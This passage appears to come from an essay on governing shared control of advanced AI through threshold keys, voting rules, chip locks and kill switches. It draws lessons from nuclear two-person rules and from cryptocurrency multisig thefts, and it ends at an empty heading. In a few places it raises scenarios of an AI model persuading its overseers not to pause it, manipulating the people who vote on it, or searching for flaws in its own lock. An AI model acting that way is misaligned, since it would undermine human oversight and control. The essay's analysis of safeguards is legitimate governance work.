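There are 84 possible groups of six founders, and 28 of them leave out the United States. But some groups are much more likely than others. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are founders because they are essential to making chips. If the five intelligence partners stayed together, they would need only one of the other four to decrypt the weights. The four chip countries could block them only if all four refused. The chip countries would need at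 least two of the United States' intelligence partners to decrypt the weights without it.

Founders who together hold enough parts of the key can override a vote, at least at first. Suppose the United States uses its majority to approve a research project that requires decrypting the weights. If four founders withhold their parts, the project can't start. Or suppose the United States vetoes the release of the weights, and six other founders decrypt them anyway. They have broken the treaty, but they have the model, and a later court ruling would not remove their copies.

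Once the weights are decrypted, the United States may regain the advantage. The model would be running in data centres, half of them on American soil, and everyday decisions would need only a simple majority. The other founders' keys would matter again only if the weights had to be decrypted for each new job.

The designers could make the two rules match by splitting the key into two parts, as in the example of the generals and judges. The United States would hold one part, and the other eight founders would share the second under a 5-of-8 rule. The United States would still need five partners to decrypt the weights, so the encryption would protect the partners as much as before, but they could no longer do it without the United States.

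The kill switches also protect the partners, but the plan does not specify whether one country's leader can use them alone. If one leader could, and each of the nine countries had an independent 2% chance per year of using its switch by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%.

Forethought concedes in a footnote on the switches that, plausibly, "the US wouldn't stand for this." It offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would restrain the United States less. If the Americans owned half the chips and seized the project, the other eight founders could destroy only their own half, which could still leave the United States with a working system.

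### Shares of keys and shares of power

Giving someone more key shares does not always give them more power. Suppose three rulers hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 shares, and an order needs 51. The first ruler can act with either of the others, but those two have only 50 shares between them, so they can't act without the first. The ruler with one share is therefore as useful to the first as the ruler with 49.

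The Banzhaf index measures each member's power by counting the groups in which that member is critical, meaning that the group could no longer act if that member left. Here the groups that can act are the first and second rulers, the first and third, and all three together. The first ruler is critical in all three groups, and each of the others in one. That makes five cases, so the index gives the first ruler 60% of the power and the others 20% each.

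A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the chance that they bring the group up to the threshold when the members join one at a time in a random order. The three rulers can join in six orders. The first ruler brings the group up to the threshold in four of them and each of the others does so in one, which gives 67%, 17% and 17%.

Governments have made this mistake. From 1958 to 1973, ministers of the six countries in the European Economic Community, which later became the European Union, used weighted voting. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) notes that Luxembourg had no power under this system.

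*Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) lists the smallest groups that could pass a decision: the three large countries, or any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. None includes Luxembourg, whose one vote could never change the result. Every other country had an even number of votes, so a group without Luxembourg either already had the 12 votes needed or had at most 10.

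A member's power can also change when another member leaves. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018), in *Brexit*, calculated that if France had left and the threshold had fallen to nine, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index would have risen from zero to 13.3%. Belgium would have had the same index, although it had two votes to Luxembourg's one. A council that removes a keyholder should therefore recalculate everyone's power, including that of members whose keys stay the same.

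The same index shows how differently MacAskill's rules treat the United States. Suppose only the nine founders have votes so far, so the United States holds 52 of the 67 votes.

| Action | Who must agree | Power of the United States | Power of each other founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | The United States alone | 100% | 0% |
| Major decision | The United States and any five others | 44% | 7% |
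| Decrypting the weights | Any six founders | 11% | 11% |

For major decisions, the United States gets the credit if it joins sixth, seventh, eighth or ninth. That happens four times in nine, so its Shapley–Shubik index is about 44%, while its Banzhaf index is only 25%. Kovács and colleagues explain that the Banzhaf index measures influence over the outcome, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a fixed prize. Rulers dividing the benefits of an AI system would probably care more about their share.

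Both measures leave out political ties, such as the friendship between the United States and its intelligence partners. They also don't show how easily a group can act. Nine equal members each have 11% of the power whether an action needs one of them or all nine. Kovács and colleagues cite an assessment which found that the European Union's 2001 voting rules gave citizens roughly equal power but set quotas so high that they practically paralysed decision-making.

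The European Union now generally requires the support of 55% of its member states, representing at least 65% of its population. At least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, so three large countries can't block one even if they have more than 35% of the population. A similar clause in MacAskill's plan could require at least two founders to block a major decision. The United States would keep its 52% but lose its sole veto, and that loss might be enough to stop it from joining.

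### Rules that expire

Aarne and Petrie considered how states might jointly control the rules built into AI chips. In their basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all must sign every change, so none can impose a rule on a rival. But the approver most willing to take risks then decides how strict the rules are. If each approver had an independent 90% chance of accepting a new safety rule, three approvers would all accept it 73% of the time, and nine only 39%. Smaller states could share one approver's key, but they would need their own rule for using it.

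The states could instead hold *n* votes, with *k* needed for a change. A large state would worry that the others might outvote it and, for instance, slow down the type of chip it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie write that a state needs at least *n* − *k* votes to protect itself, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. If a change needs six votes out of nine, three refusals still leave six in favour, so a state needs four votes to block it.

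Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. They add that a state might accept a rule without a veto if it could not tell whether it would be in the majority or be the state the majority acted against.

Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that everyone has to install new ones. A chip with an expired version would lock itself until its owner installed another. Without a deadline, a state could wait for its rivals to update first, and in the meantime keep doing what they no longer could.

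The deadline lets any approver blackmail the others, because all the chips stop if one approver refuses to sign the next version. An approver that had secretly broken the lock on its own chips could refuse in order to shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of approvers extend the current version without changing it.

That allows a different kind of cheating. Suppose five states sign a strict new version, and two of them then secretly sign an extension of the old one. Those two can keep using the old rules in a hidden data centre, because nothing in the old version shows that a newer one exists. With five approvers, the number needed for an extension determines how many must conspire in each case.

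| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who can secretly keep the old rules | Approvers who can stop all the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three signatures balances the two dangers. With only three approvers, requiring two signatures is the best balance, which lets any two approvers threaten the third with a shutdown. Some people might welcome such threats if they forced a reluctant state to share the benefits of AI or accept more safety measures.

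Aarne and Petrie describe two other remedies. Chips could prove which version they are running and block a return to an older one, although a state might hide some chips and claim to have lost them. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key in a device that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that device to further research.

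A council of five could face the same problem with orders to its drones. Under a 3-of-5 rule, members 1, 2 and 3 could sign an order to advance while members 3, 4 and 5 signed an order to retreat. Both would be valid, though only member 3 had signed twice. Any two groups of *t* members out of *n* share at least 2*t* − *n* members, so under a 4-of-5 rule at least three members would have to sign both orders. A gate can be built to accept only one order per serial number, but drones out of contact with one another might still receive different orders.

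### Starting and stopping

The power to stop a system can go to many more people than the power to start it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but might have to justify the halt to two oversight teams within an hour. If the danger seemed credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official a few hours later, and the board would decide whether to resume. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before the project trained a new model or began using one internally.

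One worried engineer could thus stop the work for an hour but not for a month, which limits the damage a saboteur could do by pretending to be worried. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff request a pause but not start one, which would better protect against sabotage but might be too slow in an emergency. The person who carries out the pauses should have no contact with the model, in case it has learned to talk people out of pausing.

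The number of people needed to stop a system also determines how many must be willing to let it run. If any two of five council members can ground the drones, the drones keep flying only while at least four members allow it. Three members could still launch the drones, but the other two could ground them immediately. In general, if any *s* of *n* members can stop a system, at least *n* − *s* + 1 must be willing to let it run.

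This differs from requiring four signatures for a launch, because three members can still launch the drones in an emergency if the fourth is ill or dead and nobody objects. In MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founders could unlock the model, but if any founder could use the kill switch alone, the model could stay in use only while all nine tolerated it.

Requiring only a few people to stop an AI makes sense when a pause does little harm. A pause usually just delays a research project, but grounding military drones during an invasion could lose the war. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every approver could have a veto over chips used for AI research, while chips that run important services would fall back on a basic set of permitted uses.

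*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a gate that needs more support to start an AI agent than to keep it running. People affected by the agent receive a special currency, which they can spend for or against it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large one of the same total. If five supporters spend 4 each, their side's support is (5 × 2)², or 100. If one opponent spends 36, the opposing side's support is only 36, even though the five supporters spent just 20 in total.

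Suppose the agent needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. It starts with a lead of 64. A second opponent then spends 9 in the next round, which raises the opposition to (6 + 3)², or 81. The lead falls to 19 and the agent stops. If the second opponent spends only 4 in the following round, the lead rises to 36, which would have been enough to keep the agent running but isn't enough to restart it. The gap between the two thresholds prevents small changes in opinion from repeatedly switching the agent on and off.

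Chandra and colleagues developed this as a mathematical model and do not intend it for cases of catastrophic or irreversible harm, where a fixed safety limit would override the vote. They think the main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate its voters. A ruling council that took advice from the AI it controlled would face the same danger, and the AI would have only five people to manipulate.

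### Changing the rules

If three members of a five-member council can rewrite its rules, they can raise the number of members needed to ground the drones from two to five. The other two members can then no longer ground the drones on their own. Changing the rules should therefore require at least as many signatures as any action the rules protect.

In *Governable AI*, the gate enforces this by loading new rules only if authorised people have signed them. The paper suggests that signatures from any *M* of *N* people could be enough, as in a parliamentary majority. A simple majority would be risky if some existing rules were meant to protect a minority.

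A council of five might require two members to stop an action, three to start one and four to change the rules. Any two members could then prevent a rule change, but four could still rewrite the rules against the fifth, and perhaps expel that member. Requiring all five to agree to rule changes would prevent this, but if one member died or lost their key before the council arranged a replacement, nobody could change the rules again.

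The rules could also be easier to loosen than to tighten. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet, under which rules for chips can only become more permissive. Designers could achieve this by never forcing owners to update, since owners would install only the versions they liked. This might suit a world that had adopted very strict rules after a disaster and wanted to relax them gradually. But nobody could make owners fix a security flaw or accept a new restriction when a new danger appeared.

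### Choosing the keyholders

The right threshold depends on who the keyholders are. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board of a US government project could be modeled on the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That board has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three can belong to the same party. If such a board controlled an AI system under a 3-of-5 rule, three members of one party could command it without the others. A 4-of-5 rule would require the approval of at least one member from outside that party.

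Dividing a country's keys among several officials might not make the officials independent. Aarne and Petrie considered giving a state's votes to representatives who could each vote differently, but noted that the state would have reason to make them all vote the same way. A council with five keys may therefore have only two or three independent members.

Keyholders also need a procedure for when one of them does not respond, a problem Ansari lists as an open question. They could copy Intelsat and lower the threshold after a delay, which is reasonable if a member is only refusing to negotiate. But if silence alone lowers the threshold, the others can gain by detaining the member or jamming their communications. A deputy with a spare key could sign instead, but plotters could also bribe or threaten the deputy.

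## What nuclear weapons show about shared control

Governments have required two or more people to act together around nuclear weapons for more than 60 years. No other form of shared control has been used for so long where a mistake could kill millions. In the United States, the president alone decides to use nuclear weapons. The two officers who turn their keys at the same moment in a bunker carry out that decision and have no part in making it. A code that arrives with the order unlocks the missiles, and the officers launch them.

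A country can therefore divide the work of guarding, unlocking and launching nuclear weapons among hundreds of people and still let one person decide whether to use them. Most American safeguards are meant to stop a rogue subordinate. A council that wanted to restrain its own members would learn more from the few cases in which governments or officers shared the decision itself.

### Two people near every weapon

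A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook. The two-person rule serves the "never" half. Whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, at least two vetted people must be there, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

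The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction since replaced, shows how much detail shared control takes. Commanders marked out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical parts. Giving one person alone the chance to tamper was a violation, even if that person did nothing. Someone could use a lavatory inside the zone alone, as long as they couldn't reach the weapon from it. The guard at the entrance could not count as the partner of a person inside, and two people with only interim certification could not form a team. The people who stored the tamper-evident seals could not install them.

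Some officials have access to secret information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections and set it off without permission. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) also bars these officials from any two-person team that could get access to a weapon.

In practice, people have broken these rules. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote that missile crews routinely slept on duty when both officers were supposed to be watching each other. Blair (2015) adds that the Air Force knowingly ignored this. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, investigators found in 2014 that 34 launch officers had been cheating in their monthly exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92. Such cheating is worse for a two-person rule than individual laziness, because colleagues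 who cover for one another in an exam may do so elsewhere.

### Two votes out of five

Launching a Minuteman, the American land-based missile, takes more than two people. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, written for a launch centre that is now a museum, describes the steps. The two officers on duty hear a coded message and check that it is genuine. They unlock a small red safe, take one key each and put the keys into switches 12 feet apart. They must turn the keys in unison, which one person could not do alone. The missiles stay in their silos until a second vote arrives from another launch centre or from an aircraft. Crews still work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, 60 feet underground, and confirm each step aloud, according to a Stars and Stripes (2025) report on an Air Force demonstration for journalists.

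In the United States, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). This is a 2-of-5 rule in which each vote needs both members of a crew. If the six officers in three crews refused to act, the launch would still go ahead. But four officers in four different crews could prevent it by refusing, unless an aircraft supplied the missing vote.

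Rough arithmetic shows why planners might like this arrangement. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of being willing to launch without orders, independently of the others. Both members of a crew must be willing, so the chance that a given crew would launch is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least two of the five crews would is about 1 in 10 million. Now suppose each officer has a 10% chance of refusing a genuine order. A single crew would fail to launch 19% of the time, but because only two of the five crews are needed, the launch as a whole would fail only 0.6% of the time.

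A ruling council could copy the Air Force's structure by giving each member two officials who must both sign. But the Air Force treats an officer who refuses a genuine order as a fault to work around, while a council would want refusals to count.

Missile submarines rely on more people in one place. Firing reportedly takes four officers, including the captain, and the missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Knight-Boyle notes that until 1997 some crews could technically launch without an outside code if they had lost contact with their commanders. For decades, therefore, only the crews' discipline prevented an unauthorised launch at sea.

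### A code from outside the room

A permissive action link is a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. Unlike a second guard, it protects against a plot that includes everyone near the weapon, and against an army seizing it.

The United States introduced these locks because it had begun placing nuclear weapons with other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, in the late 1950s. American officials had left the impression that the warheads would stay under a separate American lock and key until an attack, but congressional investigators found warheads already mounted on some allied weapons (*N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a press report from 1965). The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons for Congress, asked two scientists in 1960 to look into electronic locks. The committee's members recommended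 the locks to the president after touring NATO bases.

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, American and allied. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), came with advice from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four things such a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

| Purpose of the lock | Wiesner's assessment in 1962 |
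|---|---|
| Stop one deranged person | Existing safeguards already did this in part, and the locks would probably settle it |
| Meet the legal and political requirements of US control | Outside the scope of the technical review |
| Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle | The locks would deter this |
| Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it | Not fully possible unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock |

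The programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Some weapons would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On others, a combination lock would cover the socket for the bomb's arming plug.

Wiesner also pointed out that officials could keep the number at any level of command. They could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then use the weapon as quickly as before. The lock could therefore enforce control from Washington or change almost nothing, depending on who had the number. Some later weapons come closer to Wiesner's most difficult aim because they have sensors that detect a break-in and automatically destroy critical parts.

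Minuteman missiles, which stood on American soil under American crews, had no such lock at first. In August 1963, officials put off a decision until they had a feasibility report, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). What happened next is disputed. Blair said that the Air Force installed a panel requiring an eight-digit code to unlock the missiles, but set the code to 00000000 and told every crew. He said this was because commanders worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one.

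The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair replied with documents. In the 1973 manual, the switches are at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. An official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 programme to remove the enable code from the launch centres, so the code must have been there before. The Air Force could argue that the zeros were just a resting position and not a code, but the history still supports Blair on the most important point, that crews before 1977 did not need a number from outside to launch.

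The change came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, and because the remaining crews would be on duty more often, it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. The two-person rule could not work with only one person awake, so engineers replaced the panels with ones that needed a code sent with the launch order.

Codes also need replacing. At Minot, a base in North Dakota, maintenance teams change the Minuteman codes every year by visiting the launch sites, and a visit can take up to 20 hours, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A council that controlled millions of drones could not replace their keys by hand. It would have to send new ones over a network, which would give an attacker another way in.

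### One president and no second vote

None of these locks limits the president. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's order to use nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree to it, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The president carries a card, known as the biscuit, with codes that prove to officers at the Pentagon that the person giving the order is the president. People often call these the nuclear codes, but they don't unlock anything. The officer who checks them has no say in whether to use the weapons.

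Officers must refuse an illegal order, which gives a few of them some room to object. Robert Kehler, a general who once commanded the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that a strike order out of the blue would lead officers to ask what was happening and bring in other officials. He found it implausible that they would simply comply, but conceded it was possible in theory. The crews who launch the missiles have much less room to object, because the message they receive is reportedly about 150 characters long and doesn't explain why the president gave the order.

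Officials have twice tried to add an informal second approval to the president's launch orders. In 1974, James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, was worried about President Nixon's behaviour and told officers to check any launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, Mark Milley, the country's most senior general, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to stop a launch. Milley later told Congress that his post was part of the chain of communication but not the chain of command.

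The US president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman took control of the weapons, partly to keep them from overeager generals. At the time, no locks could do this. In 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the president would decide whether to use them.

Knight-Boyle rejects general proposals to require a second official's approval. The usual candidate is the defense secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. The same problem arises in any council where one member can replace another. The second official might also be dead or out of reach in a crisis, or the two might disagree while missiles were on their way. Giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief might also be unconstitutional. A president who wants to strike first usually has time to ask,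 so some proposals would require approval from Congress, or certificates from two cabinet members, only when the country is not already under attack. Officials might still argue about whether an attack had begun, which Knight-Boyle warns could confuse the chain of command.

Few of the proposals have much support. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher considers limits on a first strike more promising than limits on retaliation, but doubts that the bills in Congress will pass.

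### When there is no time to ask

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Detecting the attack and sending orders use up part of that time, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. In a discussion of declassified studies obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, Blair (2014) wrote that a small number of Soviet weapons could have killed the American leadership and cut its links to the forces. If only one person can give the order, killing that person may prevent the order from being given.

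In the 1950s, communications were slow and warning systems poor, so presidents gave generals advance permission to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) revealed that in April 1956 President Eisenhower let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking the United States, and that by 1959 some commanders could use them to respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. In 1961, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned that a subordinate facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war alone.

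Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if China had nothing to do with the attack. President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended revising the orders, and Johnson agreed. The last formal advance authority that Knight-Boyle could identify ended in 1992.

Officials gave up these permissions partly because they had come to think the risks outweighed the benefits. They also needed the permissions less, because better warning and communications let them reach the president sooner, and submarines that were likely to survive an attack made it less urgent to strike back at once.

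### Britain's key

Sharing control of a launch proved harder between governments than between officers. From 1959 to 1963, British crews manned 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government could therefore veto the missiles' use, which made this a 2-of-2 rule. American Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had similar controls.

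The veto covered much less than it appeared to. The United States also had bombers at British bases, and Britain had no key for those bombers. In 1952 the United States had agreed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter of joint decision", to be made "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Knight-Boyle reads the last phrase as an escape clause that let Truman act alone. A 1958 agreement set out consultation procedures but kept a similar qualification. In 1962, the United States and Britain told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits". If Britain had refused to turn its key, the United States could still have fought a nuclear war with weapons based elsewhere. A partner's veto over a shared AI system would be limited in the same way if the other partners had models of their own.

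When American cruise missiles arrived in Britain in 1983, the British had no physical key. They could have got one by buying the missiles and launchers, but Margaret Thatcher's government preferred to save the money and rely on the promise of joint decisions.

Dual keys also work only if each key is well guarded. An allied army could have overpowered the American officer at a Jupiter site and taken the key. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had orders sent to the American custodians to destroy or disable the Jupiters if anyone tried to fire them without presidential authority. An AI system shared by several countries would need a similar plan in case one of them seized the building that housed it. Destroying the chips would not be enough if the soldiers had already copied the model's weights.

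### Three briefcases in August 1991

By the 1980s, the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a briefcase linked to the nuclear command system. According to some published accounts, more than one of them had to approve a launch. According to others, the leader gave permission and the General Staff sent the orders. The briefcases are therefore not reliable proof that the Soviet Union had a working 2-of-3 or 3-of-3 rule.

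On 18 August 1991, officials opposed to Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms detained the Soviet president at a holiday home in Crimea and cut its communications. The officers in charge of his nuclear briefcase lost contact with Moscow and took the briefcase back there the next day. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff was his subordinate. For about two days, until the coup collapsed, all three briefcases were out of Gorbachev's hands and within the military leadership's reach.

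It is unclear what the plotters could have done with them. By some later accounts, the commanders of the air force, the navy and the missile forces privately agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. If so, the safeguard that mattered was these commanders' willingness to disobey.

The three keyholders were not three independent checks, because one gave orders to another. The plotters also neutralised Gorbachev's briefcase just by cutting the telephone lines, without having to steal a code. A council member is no better protected if a colleague controls the network that carries their approval.

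The nuclear briefcases were of little use for the coup itself. The plotters wanted to rule the Soviet Union, and they could not use nuclear weapons to clear a crowd from the streets of Moscow. They needed soldiers for that, and the special forces they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament. An AI-run army would have given them the ground force they lacked.

### Three officers on a submarine

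On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it had a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had broken out and wanted to fire the torpedo, but three officers had to consent, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

Almost all of this comes from what people remembered decades later. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, said that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov. Orlov's account describes a conversation rather than a formal vote. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. In Arkhipov's own account, from 1997, the dangerous moment came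 after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. The captain took this for an attack and began to dive, but Arkhipov realised that the Americans were only signalling. The officers on the mission also disagreed about whether they needed permission from Moscow to use the torpedo.

The story is therefore weak evidence for a three-key rule. It is better evidence that a colleague can calm a frightened commander, since Orlov and Arkhipov both described something like this. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine group and equal in rank to the captain, so he could object without disobeying a superior.

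### What carries over to AI

All these cases concern a weapon that no one has used in war since 1945. Most people would not notice if the locks on every American missile jammed tonight, so designers can keep the missiles locked by default. Jammed locks on a country's AI systems might stop its army within minutes, and perhaps its hospitals and power stations too, so the designers of those locks would be under constant pressure to loosen them.

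A warhead is also a physical object. If someone steals it, the guards can see that it is gone, and if it destroys its own critical parts, the thief can't use it. But someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, and destroying one copy doesn't affect the others. A warhead also has only one use, and using it would probably ruin whoever gave the order. But a council member who gained sole command of an AI workforce could use it every day to govern, spy, make weapons and keep the other members out.

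Unlike a nuclear weapon, AI can help people defeat the lock on it, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. The Pentagon can keep people who know a weapon's weaknesses away from the weapon, but nobody can separate a model such as Mythos from its knowledge of hacking. A model could also look for flaws in its lock without human help, or try to persuade the people guarding it.

| Nuclear safeguard | Nearest equivalent for AI | Where the comparison fails |
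|---|---|---|
| Two people near every weapon | Two approvals for access to the weights | Nobody is guarding a copy somewhere else |
| Unlocking code from outside | Signatures from a quorum, checked by a gate | The model may help someone find a way round the gate |
| Key switches 12 feet apart | Keyholders in different places | One thief can use several stolen keys in turn |
| Advance permission for emergencies | Standing mandates | Mandates would cover nearly all of an AI's actions |

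Keeping council members in different places still helps, because plotters would have to take over several places at once and one bomb couldn't kill the whole council. But the 12 feet between the Minuteman switches stops one person from turning both keys because they have to be turned at the same moment. Digital signatures don't need to be simultaneous, so each member's device would have to check that the right person was using it. Even then, a member under arrest could be forced to sign at gunpoint, however far away the others were.

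Independent custody carries over best to AI systems. For some critical parts, the Air Force's current rules provide for "split-handling" and "split-knowledge" procedures, which divide up who may handle a part and who may know its secrets (U.S. Air Force, 2020). A council could likewise make sure that nobody who maintains the gate also issues keys. The Minuteman dispute is a reason to check where the codes really are, since for years a panel that looked like a lock may have locked nothing. The events of August 1991 are a reason to ask who can dismiss, detain or cut off each keyholder.

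The keyholders also need independent information. American warning centres compare data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles, so a single fault is less likely to produce a convincing false alarm. Five council members who all get their intelligence from the same AI could unanimously approve a response to something that never happened. Dumbacher considers false information the main risk that AI poses to nuclear command. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that does not help if those humans are misinformed.

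Drills help both missile crews and councils, though they can teach the wrong thing. Missile crews rehearse until they can carry out a genuine order in minutes. A council would also have to practise refusing, replacing a lost key and continuing when a member does not answer. Kehler ran exercises on situations that no plan covered, to get staff used to surprise. A council could similarly practise with orders that look valid but have a hidden purpose. It would have to make some of these drills indistinguishable from real requests, because members who know that an order is fake have no reason to read it carefully.

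The pressure to give up shared consent for speed would probably be stronger with AI. Eisenhower gave generals advance permission because bombers might arrive before a telephone call got through, and drones and cyberattacks can leave even less time. The council's standing mandates would also be advance permissions, and each new threat would be a reason to broaden them. American presidents withdrew their permissions once they had better communications and weapons that could survive an attack. A council that wants to keep deciding together would likewise have to spend money on forces that can safely wait for its answer.

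## How one faction could get round the others

Cryptocurrency thefts can show how a determined faction would defeat a shared lock. Companies that hold digital money often require several people or computers to sign before any of it moves, yet thieves have taken billions of dollars from these companies. Public ledgers record when the money left and which signatures moved it, so investigators can often work out what went wrong. Nuclear history has no comparable cases, because no one is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without permission.

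Most of these thieves were outsiders. A faction on a ruling council would already have one or two genuine keys, staff inside the buildings and a good knowledge of the procedures. It could target the other keyholders or mislead them about what they are signing. It could also target the gate, the process that creates the keys, the emergency procedures or the machines.

### Several keys in the same hands

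Ronin, a service for moving money in and out of the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. In November 2021, a players' organisation that controlled a fifth let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody cancelled the permission. Hackers who broke into Sky Mavis in March 2022 could therefore produce all five signatures, and they took cryptocurrency worth about $620 million. The theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korean hackers, went unnoticed for six days.

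The rule required five of nine signatures, but Sky Mavis held four of them, so anyone inside the company needed only one more. Sky Mavis later raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped these hackers but also let any two validators freeze everyone's money by refusing to sign.

Multichain, which moved money between different blockchains, divided its keys among several servers so that none held a whole key. Chinese police detained its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May 2023. In July, more than $120 million left Multichain's wallets. The remaining staff then announced that all the servers had been running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which the staff could not access. It is still unclear who moved the money. Dividing the keys gave no protection against whoever controlled that account, and the staff could not run the service without it.

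A faction can also buy the votes it needs. Neutron, a blockchain that its developers had stopped expanding, let holders of its tokens vote on changes. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that someone spent $20,200 on enough tokens to win a vote that handed over two applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker took $1.8 million before the network's operators halted it.

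The same comparison applies to bribes, even though council members don't sell their keys on an open market. A member who expects to be expelled soon may sell their key for far less than the army it helps command is worth. A faction could also threaten a member's family or detain the member, as the Soviet plotters detained Gorbachev.

The council can defend itself by tracing who can reset, replace or use each key, and by making temporary permissions expire automatically. Tracing this access would have exposed the weaknesses at Ronin and Multichain, but it would not reveal a private deal between two members who control their keys independently.

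### Signing one thing and seeing another

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing its signers' keys. The money was in a wallet that needed approval from at least three people, according to NCC Group, a security company. When the signers made a routine transfer out of offline storage, their screens showed that transfer, but the request they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

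The false display came from Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software. Hackers appear to have broken into a Safe developer's computer and planted code aimed at Bybit, according to an interim investigation covered in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. DL News reported that the investigators had found no break-in at Bybit, and Safe said the investigators had found no flaw in the program that counted the signatures. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group.

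The signers also had separate devices for approving transactions, but they did not check the full details on them, according to an investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM. Trail of Bits points out in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the signers all used the same website. Once the thieves controlled it, deceiving three people took little more work than deceiving one.

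A council could give each member a device from a different supplier that displays the exact text of the order. Before signing, members could also phone one another and compare a short code calculated from the text. If one of them had a different text, the codes would not match. These checks would not help much with a 200-page order or one that only a machine can read. Members would then rely on a summary, and whoever wrote it could deceive them all without changing the order.

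### Approvals saved for later

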